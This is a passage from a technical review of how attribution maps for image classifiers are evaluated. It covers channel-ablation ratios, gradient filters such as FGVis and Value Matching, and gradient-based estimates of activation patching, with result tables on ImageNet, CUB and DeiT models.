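Removing parts of the image can't replace removing units. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines networks that use heart ultrasound to estimate what fraction of its blood the left ventricle pumps out. Its test replaces the ventricle in the image with a structureless patch of similar brightness and measures how much the estimate changes. The paper acknowledges that a network could get the same information from the surrounding heart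 muscle. The test would then count the ventricle as unused, even if the original estimate relied on it.

### A few channels support each class

The approach assumes that a manageable number of units supports a prediction. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give good evidence for this in a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set channels in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network distinguished one class from all the others. Random guessing is 50% accurate on this task and 0.27% accurate on the full 365-class task.

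| Channels removed, out of 512 | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important channels, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy to 64.0%. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking did not simply fit the test images.

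Turning off the 20 ski-resort channels hardly changed overall accuracy, so an ablation test has to measure accuracy on the class in question. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise reports that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class.

### The greedy search and the ratio ρ

Bau and colleagues identified the channels that matter for a class across many photographs. Zhang and McMillan look for the channels that matter for a single prediction. Their algorithm builds a set $S$ of supporting channels in the last block of the network, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50:

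1. Run the network on the clean image and record the top class and its probability $p_0$. Start with $S$ empty.
2. For every channel outside $S$, set it to zero together with the channels already in $S$, and record the new probability of the class.
3. Add the channel that gave the lowest probability to $S$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability is at most half of $p_0$.

If $S$ ended up with 20 of VGG16's 512 channels, the search would take 512 + 511 + … + 493 = 10,050 evaluations, although each one only has to recompute the layers after the block.

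Zhang and McMillan then compute the insertion score of an attribution map twice, once with the network intact and once with the channels in $S$ set to zero at every step. The pathway independence ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\mathrm{Ins}}\ \text{with}\ S\ \text{set to zero}}{V_{\mathrm{Ins}}\ \text{with the network intact}}.$$

The set depends on the image and the network but not on the map, so every method faces the same ablation.

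In the two-unit network of the first section, $S$ contains only $h_1$. The map that ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ leads through these inputs:

| Input | Output, intact | Output with $h_1$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The insertion score falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so ρ is 0.5. The opposite ranking replaces the middle input with (0, 1), where the output is 0 in both cases. Its score falls from 1/3 to 0, so ρ is 0. The map with the better insertion score depends less on $h_1$.

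In a full-sized network, the search stops when the ablation has cut the complete photograph's probability to at most half its clean value, so 0.5 is a rough reference point for ρ. If the masked images depended on the channels in $S$ as much as the photograph does, ρ would be around 0.5 or a little lower. A value well above 0.5 means that the masked images depend on those channels less than the photograph does.

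### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and McMillan computed ρ on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, and their preprint is the only source for the results on ρ. The table also lists each insertion score multiplied by ρ, which is roughly how much of the score remains. This is only approximate because the score and ρ are both averages over images.

| Method | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion score, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet50 | Insertion score, ResNet50 |
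|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.793 | 0.729 → 0.58 | 0.822 | 0.849 → 0.70 |
| FG-VCE | 0.418 | 0.487 → 0.20 | 0.457 | 0.566 → 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.453 → 0.18 | 0.433 | 0.563 → 0.24 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.368 | 0.473 → 0.17 | 0.408 | 0.516 → 0.21 |
| RISE | 0.357 | 0.431 → 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.480 → 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.357 | 0.098 → 0.03 | 0.335 | 0.154 → 0.05 |

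The 95% intervals extend about 0.01 or less on either side of each ρ. For all the established methods, including several not in the table, ρ is between about 0.34 and 0.46.

On VGG16, EQO's masked images, which show a few scattered fragments of the photograph on a grey canvas, score about 0.58 with the supporting channels turned off. Grad-CAM's masked images score less than that even with the network intact. The complete photograph also scores less under the same ablation, which at least halves its probability and so leaves it at 0.5 or below. EQO's score still drops by about a fifth, so its masked images do make some use of the original channels.

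Zhang and McMillan also removed equally many randomly chosen channels from VGG16, with three random draws per image, to test whether the drop for the existing methods came from how many channels were removed rather than which ones. The ratio was then between 0.993 and 0.996 for the existing methods and 1.001 for EQO, so the number of channels removed hardly matters.

This control is easy to pass because many randomly chosen channels are probably almost inactive on a given photograph. A harder control would remove channels that are as active as those in $S$ but have little effect on the class.

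### Support from channels outside the set

A high ρ can occur even if the masked image uses no channels that were off in the original prediction. The search stops at half the clean probability, so some channels that supported the prediction can remain outside $S$, and the optimiser can strengthen them.

Suppose only two classes matter, so the target's probability depends on its lead in class score over its rival. On the clean photograph, the channels in $S$ add 3.5 to this lead, other supporting channels add 1.5, and everything else subtracts 2. The lead is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. Removing the channels in $S$ lowers the lead to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38.

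Now suppose a masked image triples the second group's contribution to 4.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability is 0.998 with $S$ and 0.92 without it, a ratio of 0.93. Yet every channel that contributed to the output also supported the clean prediction.

A lower stopping threshold reduces this problem because the search then has to add more of the supporting channels to $S$. Zhang and McMillan tried three thresholds at three layers of VGG16, with 1,000 images per combination. Each cell gives ρ for unconstrained EQO, followed by the range for eight existing methods.

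| Layer | Stop at 25% of $p_0$ | Stop at 50% | Stop at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 3 | 0.820 / 0.250–0.350 | 0.867 / 0.408–0.499 | 0.906 / 0.567–0.634 |
| End of block 4 | 0.835 / 0.257–0.353 | 0.878 / 0.413–0.498 | 0.916 / 0.570–0.640 |
| End of block 5 | 0.726 / 0.214–0.279 | 0.799 / 0.360–0.426 | 0.852 / 0.494–0.557 |

The existing methods roughly follow the threshold, as they should if their masked images use the supporting channels much as the photograph does. EQO, however, keeps at least 73% of its insertion score even when the ablation leaves the photograph with at most a quarter of its probability. Strengthening a few leftover channels could still explain part of this, but only if those channels made little difference to the original prediction.

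The result also holds across all three layers, not only at the end of the network. The gap between EQO and the nearest existing method is at least 0.27 in every cell.

### Birds and a newer convolutional network

On 500 CUB bird photographs with VGG16, unconstrained EQO had a ρ of 0.736, compared with 0.540 for FG-VCE, 0.482 for Grad-CAM and 0.442 for RISE. The comparison is useful because insertion scores alone barely distinguish EQO from Grad-CAM, at 0.783 and 0.743. With the supporting channels off, EQO's score falls to about 0.58 and Grad-CAM's to about 0.36.

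ConvNeXt-Tiny gave a similar result on 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion score | ρ | Approximate score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.791 | 0.865 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.588 | 0.553 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 0.541 | 0.514 | 0.28 |

Here the two existing methods score slightly above 0.5, so their masked images depend on the supporting channels a little less than the photographs do. EQO still scores more than 0.3 higher than either method.

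### Why Integrated Gradients has a low ρ

Integrated Gradients has the lowest ρ on ResNet50 and one of the lower values on VGG16, although its cosine similarity to the clean activations is lower than EQO's at the end of both networks. The ablation test suggests more rerouting for EQO than for Integrated Gradients, whereas cosine similarity alone would suggest the reverse.

Both measurements can be right because ρ covers only the output that the masked images recover, whereas the cosine covers every activation in the layer, including many that don't affect the class. Scattered pixels can disturb most of these activations while the little probability that remains still comes from the usual channels.

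The formula also gives most weight to the steps of the insertion test with the highest probability. Let $p_q$ be the intact probability when a fraction $q$ of the image is masked, and $s_q$ the share of it that survives the ablation. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_q s_q\, p_q}{\sum_q p_q}.$$

Suppose the probabilities at five steps are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.45, and the last step shows almost the whole image. If 90% of the probability remains at each of the first four steps and 35% at the last, ρ is only about 0.41. The first four masked images hardly depend on the supporting channels, but they have little effect on ρ because their probabilities are so small.

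EQO's masked images probably get high probabilities even when little of the photograph is left, so its ρ describes much more of the insertion test. A low ρ is therefore informative only when the insertion score is high enough that there is an output to explain. Zhang and McMillan leave Integrated Gradients, saliency maps and SmoothGrad out of their main comparison of ρ because those methods have low insertion scores. Comparing methods at equal probability would be fairer.

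### Tokens on a vision transformer

On DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan used 500 images and ablated patch tokens instead of channels. The greedy search selects the tokens whose masking most reduces the probability of the clean class, and the ratio compares insertion scores with and without these tokens.

| Method | Token ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.467 | 0.440 to 0.495 |
| SLOC | 0.462 | 0.441 to 0.482 |
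| Unconstrained EQO | 0.453 | 0.423 to 0.483 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.387 | 0.370 to 0.404 |
| LeGrad | 0.370 | 0.352 to 0.388 |
| Transformer Explainability | 0.364 | 0.347 to 0.381 |

AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, and SLOC, another attribution method, have slightly higher token ratios than EQO. Zhang and McMillan therefore base their case for rerouting in the transformer mainly on the black-canvas test and on how far the attention outputs move. They use the token ratio only as supporting evidence that ClipGrad changes what the same optimiser depends on.

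The weak result may arise because a token represents a place in the image, whereas a channel represents a single pattern. If a mask keeps pixels on a dog's head but the network now responds to them through different features, the output will still depend on the tokens for the head, so the token ratio would be low despite the rerouting. Removing individual features from all tokens at once would be closer to the channel test.

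### Setting activations to zero or to their mean

Researchers who ablate parts of language models are often wary of setting activations to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the objection that zero is an arbitrary value and warns that using it can take a network far off-distribution. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), this typically happens in networks trained without randomly dropping layers.

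Mean ablation instead replaces a unit's value with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the unit's value on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests a constant chosen to reduce the network's performance as little as possible.

The choice between mean and zero ablation affects what the test measures. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into an average over reference inputs and a deviation that varies with the current input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. A large effect from zeroing is evidence that the network depends on the component, but part of the effect may come from losing the average, which carries no information about the current input.

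Setting a unit to zero is easier to justify for ReLU channels, which normally output zero when a pattern is absent. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

Zhang and McMillan chose zero ablation because mean ablation can add something like a feature to the image, and it gave some ratios above 1. Suppose a supporting channel has an average activation of 0.5, but only 0.1 on a heavily masked image. Mean ablation would raise the activation to 0.5, adding evidence for the class, and the "ablated" score could be higher than the intact one.

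Setting several channels to zero together can create a combination that no photograph produces, such as a dog's ears and fur without the usual signs of a face. The type of ablation can also change which attribution methods perform best in a test. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some gradient-based methods did well on language models when the test copied activations from another input, but much worse when it set them to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this reason. For ρ, resample ablation would be a useful check, because it uses activations that real images produce and is less likely than mean ablation to give every image a weak version of the same feature.

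### Limits of the greedy search

The greedy search can miss redundant channels. If two channels carry the same evidence and the later layers need only one of them, removing either one alone changes nothing. The search would first choose channels with smaller individual effects and might halve the probability before it reached the pair. A masked image that relied on the pair would keep its score, and ρ would overestimate the rerouting.

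Ablation alone can also create new paths through the network. Khakzar and colleagues showed with their greedy algorithm that removing active units can turn on units that were off. In VGG16, this could happen in the two hidden layers between the last convolutional block and the class scores.

Neither problem arises in the main test on ResNet50. After its last block, the network only averages each channel over the image and applies one layer of weights, so each channel contributes separately to the class scores and there are no later units to turn on. EQO's ρ is higher on ResNet50 than on VGG16, so these two problems are unlikely to have produced the result.

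### Low values and the missing cut-off

The retained pixels may contain no real evidence for the class even when ρ is low. Bau and colleagues examined an adversarial attack that made a network label a ski resort as a bedroom. The attack weakened the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and activated detectors for beds, heads and sofas where there were none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the channels most important to the original and target classes changed most.

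A mask could create false evidence in the same way, but in the channels that supported the clean prediction. Setting those channels to zero would remove both the false and the real evidence, so ρ would be low. The black-canvas test covers this case, because any evidence found on a black canvas must come from the perturbation.

There is also no value of ρ above which a map counts as unfaithful. Grad-CAM uses the same formula everywhere, yet its ρ is 0.388 on VGG16 with ImageNet, 0.482 on VGG16 with CUB and 0.553 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. A cut-off at 0.5 would reject it only on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and raising the stopping threshold from 50% to 75% would push its ρ above 0.5 on VGG16 with ImageNet too. Values of ρ are comparable only for the same network, images, layer and threshold. Even then, a statistically clear difference, such as 0.418 for FG-VCE and 0.358 for Grad-CAM++ on VGG16, may only reflect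 where on the insertion curve each method gets its probability.

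## Filtering the gradient to keep activations near their original values

Ablation can reveal rerouting only after an optimiser has finished its map. A gradient filter is meant to prevent rerouting during the search by removing the backward signal from units that the original prediction did not use. Wagner and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 with FGVis, which lets the explanation activate a unit only if the original image also activated it. If each unit indicates a feature, such as an edge or an object part, at one location, the explanation can contain a feature at a location only if the image has it there.

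### The activation limit in FGVis

Let $h$ be a unit's activation on the original image and $\tilde h$ its activation on the masked image. In a ReLU network, FGVis requires $0 \le \tilde h \le h$ for every hidden unit.

Wagner and colleagues considered three ways to enforce this limit. A penalty in the loss would add another weight to tune. An extra layer that resets any excess activation to $h$ would guarantee the limit but change the network being explained. They instead left the forward pass unchanged and used only the gradient of such a layer. The backward signal passes through a unit if $\tilde h$ is within the limits and becomes zero otherwise.

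They tested the filter on the 1,000 photographs for which their optimiser had always produced the least likely class without it. With the filter, the optimiser succeeded on two of the photographs for VGG16 and on none for AlexNet, ResNet50 or GoogLeNet. Confidence was low in both successes, and they assume that those two photographs contained some evidence for the class.

Because FGVis masks each colour channel separately, its explanations can also show which colours matter. Explanations for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans consisted mostly of edges. The team then swapped the colour channels of correctly classified photographs. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. This experiment uses no masks and supports what the explanations suggested about colour, although it included only 42 school buses and 21 minivans.

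### Deriving Value Matching

Zhang and McMillan add a filter called ClipGrad to EQO. Its main version, Value Matching (VM), blocks changes that would move an activation away from its clean value in either direction. They derive VM by adding a second loss to the insertion loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ins}}$.

Let $\gamma_j = \partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ins}} / \partial \tilde h_j$ be the gradient for unit $j$. The optimiser lowers the loss, so a positive $\gamma_j$ pushes the activation down and a negative one pushes it up. The second loss penalises distance from the clean value, weighted by how strongly the unit affects the insertion loss:

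$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}} = \beta_{\mathrm{int}} \sum_j |\gamma_j|\,|h_j - \tilde h_j|.$$

The derivation treats the weight $|\gamma_j|$ as a constant. The slope of $|h_j - \tilde h_j|$ is +1 when $\tilde h_j$ is above the clean value and −1 when it is below, so the total gradient is

$$\tilde\gamma_j = \gamma_j + \beta_{\mathrm{int}}\,|\gamma_j|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde h_j - h_j).$$

With $\beta_{\mathrm{int}} = 1$, the two terms have the same size, so they either cancel or add up to $2\gamma_j$. Moving the factor of 2 into the step size, and counting a unit at exactly its clean value with those below it, gives

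$$\tilde\gamma_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma_j > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h_j \le h_j, \\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma_j \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h_j > h_j, \\ \gamma_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a unit has a clean value of 1.0 and the mask has reduced it to 0.4. If its gradient is 0.2, the matching term adds −0.2 and the total is zero, so the insertion loss can't push the unit further down. If its gradient is −0.2, the matching term again adds −0.2, and the total of −0.4 still pushes the unit back towards 1.0. If the unit's value is 1.3 instead, the matching term has the opposite sign, so the filter keeps a positive gradient and zeroes a negative one.

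The outward pushes cancel exactly only when $\beta_{\mathrm{int}}$ is 1. A smaller weight would weaken them without cancelling them, and a larger one would turn them into pulls towards the clean value. VM blocks outward pushes without adding any pull.

The rule uses only signs, so it needs no separate weight for each layer. A plain squared-error penalty would need them because activation scales differ between layers. But the cancellation also removes the derivation's initial weighting by relevance, so VM applies the same rule to all units, whether they barely affect the class or decide it.

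### One-sided and binary rules

FGVis treats the same unit differently. At 0.4 the unit is within the limits, so FGVis passes both gradients, including the one that would push the unit further down. At 1.3 the unit is outside the limits, so FGVis blocks both, including the one that would bring it back.

Zhang and McMillan also test three looser rules:

- Activated Value Matching (AVM) blocks only decreases below the clean value.
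- Inactivated Value Matching (IVM) blocks only increases above the clean value.
- Inactivated Binary Matching (IBM) blocks only increases in units that were off on the clean input.

| Clean value | Current value | Push | FGVis | VM | AVM | IVM | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | down | keep | block | block | keep | keep |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | up | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | down | block | keep | keep | keep | keep |
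| 1.0 | 1.3 | up | block | block | keep | block | keep |
| 0 | 0.2 | down | block | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 0 | 0.2 | up | block | block | keep | block | block |

IBM lets the optimiser strengthen any unit that was already active, even weakly. It would therefore allow cases like the two-class example in the previous section, where a masked image tripled the contribution of some supporting channels.

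IBM also resembles Guided Backpropagation in that both discard backward signals according to their sign. Guided Backpropagation can produce maps that don't depend on the later layers. To check whether IBM has the same problem, Zhang and McMillan randomised VGG16 from the last layer down and recomputed the IBM map for a photograph of a sea lion. The animal's shape gradually disappeared, as it should if the map depends on the later layers, but they show this for only one photograph.

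### Costs and gains on ImageNet

Each table cell gives the value for VGG16, then ResNet50. The cosine and squared error compare activations in the last block with the clean ones.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ρ | Cosine | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 0.793 / 0.822 | 0.344 / 0.592 | 3.619 / 1.494 |
| EQO with IBM | 0.566 / 0.626 | 0.081 / 0.093 | 0.423 / 0.458 | 0.658 / 0.757 | 0.629 / 0.415 |
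| EQO with AVM | 0.557 / 0.601 | 0.080 / 0.113 | 0.424 / 0.413 | 0.628 / 0.766 | 0.952 / 0.399 |
| EQO with VM | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 0.360 / 0.422 | 0.688 / 0.758 | 0.545 / 0.412 |
| EQO with IVM | 0.489 / 0.561 | 0.130 / 0.135 | 0.365 / 0.417 | 0.656 / 0.743 | 0.567 / 0.435 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 / 0.553 | 0.119 / 0.142 | 0.358 / 0.421 | 0.640 / 0.708 | 0.573 / 0.495 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 / 0.516 | 0.130 / 0.149 | 0.368 / 0.408 | 0.583 / 0.661 | 0.671 / 0.577 |

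VM lowers EQO's insertion score by about 30% on both networks, and IBM lowers it by about a quarter. With either one, EQO still scores higher than FG-VCE, the best existing method on this test, and its deletion score improves. On the CUB bird photographs with VGG16, VM lowered the insertion score only from 0.778 to 0.724, slightly below Grad-CAM's 0.728.

The cosines and squared errors are weak evidence that the filter works, because ClipGrad constrains the same activations that these measures compare. ρ is a more independent measure, because the optimisation does not use the ablation. VM reduces ρ from 0.793 to 0.360 on VGG16, and across all nine combinations of layer and stopping threshold, ρ stays close to the lowest values of the existing methods. The filter therefore makes EQO depend on the supporting channels only about as much as Grad-CAM++ does.

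Multiplying each insertion score by ρ estimates how much of the score remains after the ablation. On VGG16, this is about 0.24 for IBM and 0.18 for VM. The difference is as large as the gap between their insertion scores, and the same holds on ResNet50. Nearly all of IBM's advantage over VM therefore seems to come from outside the supporting channels, though the products are approximate.

Zhang and McMillan also tested whether the maps depend on the random colours that EQO uses as references. They generated three maps for each of 100 photographs on VGG16 and compared the top fifth of the pixels in each map. The number of these pixels shared by two maps, divided by the number in either, averaged 0.913 for VM and 0.842 for IBM. They made only one unconstrained map per photograph, so we can't tell whether the filter made the maps more stable.

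Filtering made the maps less scattered. The largest connected patch contained 75.7% of the top pixels with VM and 61.2% with IBM, compared with 2.4% without a filter. All 100 unconstrained maps met the definition of fragmented, compared with 23 of the 300 IBM maps and none of the 300 VM maps.

A VM map takes 1.58 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 6.34 seconds for RISE and 33.50 for Extremal Perturbation, when each method processes as many images at once as it can.

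All the ClipGrad results come from Zhang and McMillan's preprint, and nobody seems to have replicated them independently. The older FGVis rule has somewhat broader support, because Zhang and McMillan built it into their optimiser and it limited the black-canvas targets to 0.1% on all four networks they tried. They compared the two rules only on this test, so their results don't show whether restoring overshooting units makes VM better than FGVis on photographs.

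### Results across architectures

The rules differ much more on the black-canvas test than on photographs. The table gives the share of requested classes that the optimiser reached.

| Network | No filter | VM | IVM | IBM | AVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 93.8% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| ResNet50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
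| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 20.7% |

The low rates for VM, IVM and IBM are unsurprising, because a black canvas activates few of the features that a class needs and all three rules restrict increases above the canvas's activations. A filter that zeroed every gradient would also produce low rates, so the insertion scores on photographs are needed to show that the optimiser can still find evidence when it is present.

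AVM allows every increase, so its failure on AlexNet and VGG16 is easy to understand. It does no better there than having no filter. Its success on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet is harder to explain. AlexNet and VGG16 are simple chains of layers, while the other two have parallel branches. In ResNet50, a block adds its input $h_\ell$ to the result $g(h_\ell)$ of its own layers:

$$h_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g(h_\ell) + h_\ell\big).$$

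Zhang and McMillan suggest that mixing filtered signals with ones that bypass the filter can limit the effect of a one-sided rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because GoogLeNet's branches don't include a direct copy of the input, and AVM still reached a fifth of the targets on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which does have one. ConvNeXt-Tiny also uses a different kind of normalisation and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that allows small negative activations. Zhang and McMillan think these differences matter too, but did not vary them separately.

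AVM also shows that similar activations on photographs don't guarantee that a method will pass the black canvas test. On 500 photographs with ConvNeXt-Tiny, AVM had the highest cosine of all the methods tested (0.766) and the lowest squared error (0.043). On VGG16, its ρ was almost identical to IBM's, although IBM passed the test and AVM failed it.

The filter lowers the insertion score more on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where neither rule beat Grad-CAM on both measures. VM reduced the score from 0.791 to 0.513, below Grad-CAM's 0.588 and RISE's 0.541, although its ρ of 0.492 was the lowest of all. IBM scored 0.606, but its ρ of 0.573 was higher than Grad-CAM's 0.553.

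Zhang and McMillan applied VM to the outputs of the attention modules in all 12 blocks of the transformer DeiT-Small. The cosine at the last of these modules rose from 0.826 to 0.918, compared with 0.871 for the best existing method, but VM constrains that module directly. The token ratio, which comes from a separate ablation, fell by only 0.056 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.083), from 0.453 to 0.397. Transformer Explainability had a lower token ratio of 0.364 without any filter, so the evidence that VM makes EQO follow the clean computation is modest on this network.

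### Filtering early or late layers

Most of VM's effect on VGG16 comes from the start of the network. Each convolution, ReLU and pooling step is numbered below as a separate layer, so layers 1–4 contain only the first two convolutions.

| Layers filtered | Insertion | Deletion | Squared error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.550 | 0.114 | 0.610 | 0.664 |
| 1–8 | 0.544 | 0.113 | 0.584 | 0.673 |
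| 1–16 | 0.525 | 0.113 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| 16–30 | 0.430 | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.603 |
| All | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 | 0.688 |

Filtering only the first four layers gives nearly the same cosine similarity in the last block as filtering every layer, and a higher insertion score. Filtering only the later layers gives a lower insertion score and moves the activations further from the clean ones. Zhang and McMillan consider this consistent with early changes spreading forward through the network.

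The texture of the mask could also explain most of the gain in cosine. Units in the first two convolutions respond only to tiny patches, so a filter there mainly restricts new edges and speckles. The maps could then be less scattered even if the filter has no direct effect on how later layers recognise the class. The comparison doesn't include ρ or the black-canvas test for the partly filtered networks, and either would help to show whether an early filter also prevents rerouting.

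### Blocked gradients and forward activations

The filter changes the gradient the optimiser uses, but it doesn't limit what the network computes. In the two-unit network of the first section, the clean hidden values are (1, 0). Suppose the search has reached $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, where the hidden values are (0.1, 0.4), and a limit on the mask's area holds $x_2$ at 0.2.

VM blocks the gradient that would raise $h_2$, because $h_2$ is above its clean value of 0. It keeps the gradient that would raise $h_1$ towards 1, and following that gradient raises $x_1$. When $x_1$ reaches 1.0, the hidden values are (0.2, 0.6). Despite the block, $h_2$ has risen by 0.2, twice as much as $h_1$. The extra layer that Wagner and colleagues rejected would have held $h_2$ at zero, but only by changing the network.

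The filter is also inactive during the insertion test, so nothing restricts the activations on the test images.

How close the edited activations stay to the clean ones also depends on the rest of the optimiser. With VM but no limit on the mask's area, the insertion score was 0.127 and the cosine was 0.290, lower than the 0.344 of unconstrained EQO. Replacing the nested masks with a simple area penalty gave at best an insertion score of 0.464 and a cosine of 0.648. The number of masks and steps mattered less. The insertion score stayed between 0.491 and 0.532 with three or nine masks instead of five, or with 50 to 300 steps per mask instead of 100.

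The filter can also hide real evidence. At the input (1, 0), the two-unit network still gives its full output, which comes entirely from $h_2$. VM blocks the gradient through $h_2$, and $h_1$ is off, so no gradient reaches $x_1$. This suits the investigator from the first section, but the engineer would not see that the first sensor is enough on its own.

The same could happen with photographs. A unit may be off only because something else in the image suppresses it, and masking that part would let the unit respond to pixels already in the image. VM would treat this response as an artefact. EQO's loss of 0.217 in insertion score on VGG16 may therefore include some real as well as invented evidence, and none of the tests separates the two.

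### Penalties on activations and masks

Other recent methods use the penalty that Wagner and colleagues avoided. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network for each image to produce a mask. Its loss includes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d\big(h_\ell, \tilde h_\ell\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the clean and masked activations at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of that layer. Further terms keep the class probabilities close to the original, make the mask small, smooth and nearly binary, and require the same label when random noise replaces the background. *Med-CAM* (2026) applies the same activation loss to medical classifiers.

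Unlike VM, this penalty pulls activations back to their clean values, but it conflicts with the aim of a small mask. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), a longer paper on the method, reports that with the matching losses alone, the mask grew to nearly the whole image. This is expected, since the complete image matches itself perfectly.

The explanation therefore depends on the relative weights of the terms, and changing them can expand it from a small part of a dog to the whole animal. Suhail and colleagues set the weights separately for each image. In five examples, the weight on the mask's area was about 11 to 53 times the weight on matching activations.

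In the same examples, the network's confidence often rose sharply when it was given only the explanation. For a photograph of apples it went from 0.10 to 0.62, and for a window shade from 0.22 to 0.78. Suhail and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of irrelevant background. But if the last-layer activations had matched the clean ones, the confidence would not have changed, so the match must have been far from complete in units that affect the class. The two papers illustrate the method with example images and don't measure how similar the activations are, so we can't compare the method with ClipGrad.

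An older approach constrains the mask and leaves the hidden units free. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the objective of Fong and Vedaldi's original method, which looks for a mask $z$ that removes the evidence for the class:

$$\min_z\; f(x_z) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \mu\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

Here $x_z$ is the masked image, and $\mathrm{TV}$ (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so a speckled mask has a high penalty. Extremal Perturbation, the successor to this method, replaces the size penalty with a fixed area.

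Extremal Perturbation is a strong alternative to ClipGrad. Without constraining hidden activations, it gets about the same ρ as VM on VGG16 and a slightly lower ρ on ResNet50. VM has higher insertion scores and can mark finer detail. Running EQO with a smoothness penalty instead of ClipGrad could show how much of the drop in ρ requires a filter on activations. Zhang and McMillan's ablations don't include this combination.

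## Gradient estimates of the effect of changing a hidden unit

Ablation needs a new run of the network for every unit or group of units it switches off. This becomes impractical in large language models, which predict the next word or word fragment (token) of a text. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts about 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the effect of changing each activation, and it produces all the estimates at once.

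The gradient method estimates the effect of activation patching, which, like resample ablation, replaces a hidden unit's value with its value on a second input and measures how the output changes. The two inputs usually differ in one detail, such as whether the prompt is about Barcelona or Beijing.

Let $h$ be a unit's activation on the clean input, $\tilde h$ its activation on the second input, and $L$ the output measure, such as the log probability of the correct next token. The true effect and its estimate are

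$$\Delta = L(h \leftarrow \tilde h) - L(h), \qquad \hat\Delta = (\tilde h - h)^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

Estimating the effects of changing every hidden unit takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients, while measuring the true effects takes one forward pass per unit.

In the two-unit network of the first section, moving from (1, 1) to (1, 0) changes $h_1$ from 1 to 0 and $h_2$ from 0 to 1. The output is their sum, so its gradient with respect to each unit is 1, and the estimated effects are −1 and +1. Both estimates are exact, and the output stays the same because the two effects cancel. The input gradient left out the effect of $h_2$ because that unit's gate was closed. Attribution patching includes this effect because it measures the change in $h_2$ by running the network on the second input, and takes the gradient with respect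 to $h_2$ itself, after the gate. The estimates are exact only because the output is a linear function of the hidden units.

### Saturation and averaging along the path

Suppose a hidden value passes through a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which levels off at 0 and 1. At $z = 6$ the output is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025. If $z$ is moved to 0, the gradient estimate of the change in output is −0.015, but the true change is −0.498, about 34 times as large.

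Applying Integrated Gradients to the hidden value, along the path from $h$ to $\tilde h$, fixes this problem. The average slope over all points on the path, multiplied by the change in the hidden value, gives the exact effect of the change. In the sigmoid example, a few well-placed points are enough.

| Slope taken at | Average slope | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0025 | −0.015 |
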